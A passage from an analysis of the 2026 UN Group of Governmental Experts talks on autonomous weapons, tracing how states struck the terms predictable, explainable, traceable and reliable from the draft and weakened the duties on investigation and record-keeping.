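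Israel objected on more basic grounds, arguing that IHL requires attackers to make reasonable efforts to assess the harm they expect, using the information reasonably available to them, but does not separately require a weapon's effects to be predictable. It therefore wanted to delete "anticipated" from the proposed ban and keep only the requirement that attackers be able to limit the effects.

Israel is right that the law allows for reasonable mistakes, and the draft already did too, because it banned attacks only if people could not anticipate the effects "as required by IHL". Without the word "anticipated", the ban might have allowed an unpredictable munition in a town as long as the munition had a timer and a boundary.

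China proposed deleting "predictable", "explainable" and "traceable", which would have left only "reliable". It wanted to avoid interfering in states' domestic affairs and to leave room for national regulation. The United States, which had denied that the law contains any general duty to understand weapons, wanted to tie the measures more closely to the existing rules on attacks. As a compromise, South Korea suggested moving the four terms to a separate paragraph and only encouraging states to apply them.

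### The UK and Utrecht proposals

The UK proposed dropping "traceable" and relying on "explainable", because it considered the two ideas closely related. The dispute over the Kargu-2 drone in Libya shows why they are better kept separate. Basic records could have settled that dispute without explaining how the drone's software recognised anything. The proposal would also have made traceability depend on "explainable", which the Chair removed the next day.

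Utrecht University, in its joint statement with the Asia-Pacific Institute, also suggested a way to keep the substance of the terms even if states could not agree on the words. According to the United Nations transcript, it argued that other parts of the draft already covered much of their content. The ban on weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate covered predictability, the provisions on testing and biased data covered reliability, and those on understanding the weapons covered explainability.

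Traceability was the least well covered, so Utrecht proposed adding to the paragraph on investigations that states should retain enough records, such as operational logs, to recount and review how their autonomous weapons functioned. This wording was more concrete than "traceable", and it answered India and Israel's question about what that term would require.

The proposal was still modest. The sentence used "should", covered only a state's ability to review its own weapons, and did not give investigators from another state access to the logs. It also let states decide which records were sufficient, so an army might have counted the launch settings as enough, even if it had no record of what happened after take-off. But a state that had accepted the sentence would have found it harder to defend keeping no records.

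### How the terms disappeared

On 3 September, the Chair circulated a revised draft that no longer mentioned explainability. He restored "adequately" before "reliable", but not before "predictable" or "traceable". He also softened the requirement that states ensure people understand the weapons, so that states would ensure people *can* understand them. The United States had proposed similar wording the day before. According to the United Nations, the Chair explained that states could not easily ensure understanding.

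That afternoon the United States said it preferred to delete the provision containing the remaining terms, and that keeping them would take considerably more work. Israel agreed and objected particularly to "traceable". Pakistan, Ireland, Austria, Switzerland, Panama, Belgium and Peru defended the provision. Switzerland asked how a state could comply with IHL if it could not predict the effects of its weapons. Pakistan was willing to accept qualifiers, while Peru wanted explainability restored if other states reopened the compromise. The Chair postponed the matter.

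The GGE adopted its report the following night, after the Chair proposed stopping the clock so that the session could run past its deadline. Human Rights Watch reported that the GGE had removed all four terms by then. The table summarises the changes.

| Text | What it asked people to understand | Which of the four terms it included |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 draft | Capabilities, limitations and anticipated effects | None |
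| Chair's August 2026 proposals | The same | All four |
| Draft of 3 September | The same, but only that people "can" understand them | Reliability, predictability and traceability |
| Adopted report, as the Chair summarised it | That people can understand the use and anticipated effects | None |

Human Rights Watch blames Russia and the United States, among others, for insisting on changes to widely supported provisions. The final bargaining took place outside the public sessions, so the transcripts don't show what any state got in return for giving up the terms.

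The consensus rule probably helped the states that objected to the terms. Pakistan or Ireland could have blocked a report that left the terms out, just as the United States could have blocked one that included them. But many supporters of the terms badly wanted a report that could lead to treaty negotiations, and several had said they would accept a weaker text as a starting point. Ireland reasoned that the list of elements was not exhaustive, so states could reintroduce missing concepts later.

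### The dispute over investigations

The December draft said that states "must ensure effective internal mechanisms" for investigating and reporting incidents that might involve violations of IHL, and for taking appropriate action. In August the Chair clarified that this applied only to a state's own use of autonomous weapons.

Russia wanted to delete the paragraph because it considered it an attempt to interfere in states' internal affairs. Pakistan replied that the word "internal" prevented such interference, since each state could choose its own institutions and procedures. Ukraine argued that states have a customary duty to investigate effectively, and that this duty is not entirely within their domestic jurisdiction.

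The United States objected to "must" because it thought the paragraph turned a good way of implementing the law into a legal obligation. India also doubted that the requirement came from existing IHL, though it accepted the general principle. Turkey and China preferred "should". Belgium and the United Arab Emirates suggested tying the duty to states' existing obligations under international law.

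The objectors' concern about the paragraph's scope was reasonable. The customary duty to investigate covers war crimes, but the paragraph also covered incidents that might not be crimes, such as the strike on the bus, and this was its main practical value.

On 3 September the Chair kept "must" but removed the words about investigation, reporting and appropriate action, to avoid dictating how states organised their internal affairs. The UK noticed that this left the mechanisms without a stated purpose, and suggested mechanisms for "addressing" incidents. An army could claim to meet even that requirement with a procedure for compensating victims or answering journalists, without examining the weapon.

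The United States then proposed that states "need to" have such mechanisms, reserving "must" for existing legal obligations. The UK and South Korea agreed, but Panama wanted to keep "must" and Russia wanted only to encourage states to have them. The Chair was about to suggest "need to" when Russia objected again. In his later summary of the adopted report, the Chair mentioned measures on responsibility and accountability but did not describe any duty to investigate.

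### What the adopted report protects

The elements in the report are not a treaty. The GGE recommended that the Convention's review conference in November endorse them without prejudice to future discussions. According to the United Nations, Turkey stated for the record shortly before the adoption that the elements do not create, alter or expand states' obligations. It added that "must" in the text applies to each state only to the extent of its existing duties.

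By the same reasoning, if the report cannot add to existing obligations, leaving out four words cannot remove any, so the deletions do limited damage. The rules on attacks still apply, and a state that used an unpredictable munition in a town could not cite the GGE's deletion of "predictable" as a defence.

The adopted text also keeps some provisions that support understanding these weapons before use. Human Rights Watch notes that the text restricts systems that cannot comply with IHL and affirms that compliance requires human control and judgement. The Chair said the text's risk-reduction measures are based on the requirement that people can understand the use and anticipated effects of these weapons in different circumstances.

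"Can be understood" is weaker than "are understood". A munition can satisfy "can be understood" if its manufacturer's engineers understand its weakness with buses, even if the commander who decides on the attack has never heard of it. The weaker wording therefore helps most with weapons that nobody understands, and least when the information exists but has not reached the commander.

It is less clear what happened to the separate ban on using weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit. Neither Human Rights Watch nor the Chair mentions it when summarising the report. The legal reviews had been in paragraph 38, but on the last day, Turkey referred to them as being in paragraph 37. Since the day before, the Group had apparently deleted or merged at least one earlier paragraph, possibly the one containing the ban.

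The two summaries offer much less protection after use. Neither mentions logs, explanations or a duty to preserve the software used in an attack. The shortened paragraph that delegations discussed on 3 September had already omitted Utrecht's sentence on operational logs. In the bus case, the army could have failed to keep any record of the engagement without clearly departing from either summary. An investigator would still have to rely on national policy and the general duties to investigate and report violations.

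The final report also no longer refers to design and development, according to Human Rights Watch. Brazil had defended an earlier reference because the design phase largely determines whether users can later comply with the rules. Record-keeping, for example, depends on design, since an investigator cannot recover camera images that the munition was never able to store or transmit.

### The mandate of November 2026

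By September, 76 states supported negotiating a binding treaty, including 70 parties to the Convention, more than half of the Convention's parties. On 21 November, the review conference instead gave a group of governmental experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement and stressed that a binding instrument was still possible. The UN Secretary-General had wanted states to conclude one by the end of 2026.

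The mandate uses "develop" because some delegations would not accept "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The United States and Russia opposed a binding agreement. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate watered down, and the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate a treaty.

Under the new mandate, supporters of the four terms have time to define them, which they did not have in the last week of the September talks. They could also return to Utrecht's sentence on logs, which may be easier to agree on than the word "traceable". But they will start from a text that omits the four terms, and if the group continues to decide by consensus, states that opposed the terms can keep them out.

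Supporters could try to avoid that obstacle by negotiating elsewhere. The ICRC points to a UN General Assembly committee resolution of October 2026, in which 163 states called for negotiations on an instrument. Russia considers talks outside the Convention counterproductive. A separate treaty could require predictability and logs without Russian or American agreement, but it would not bind either country unless that country joined.
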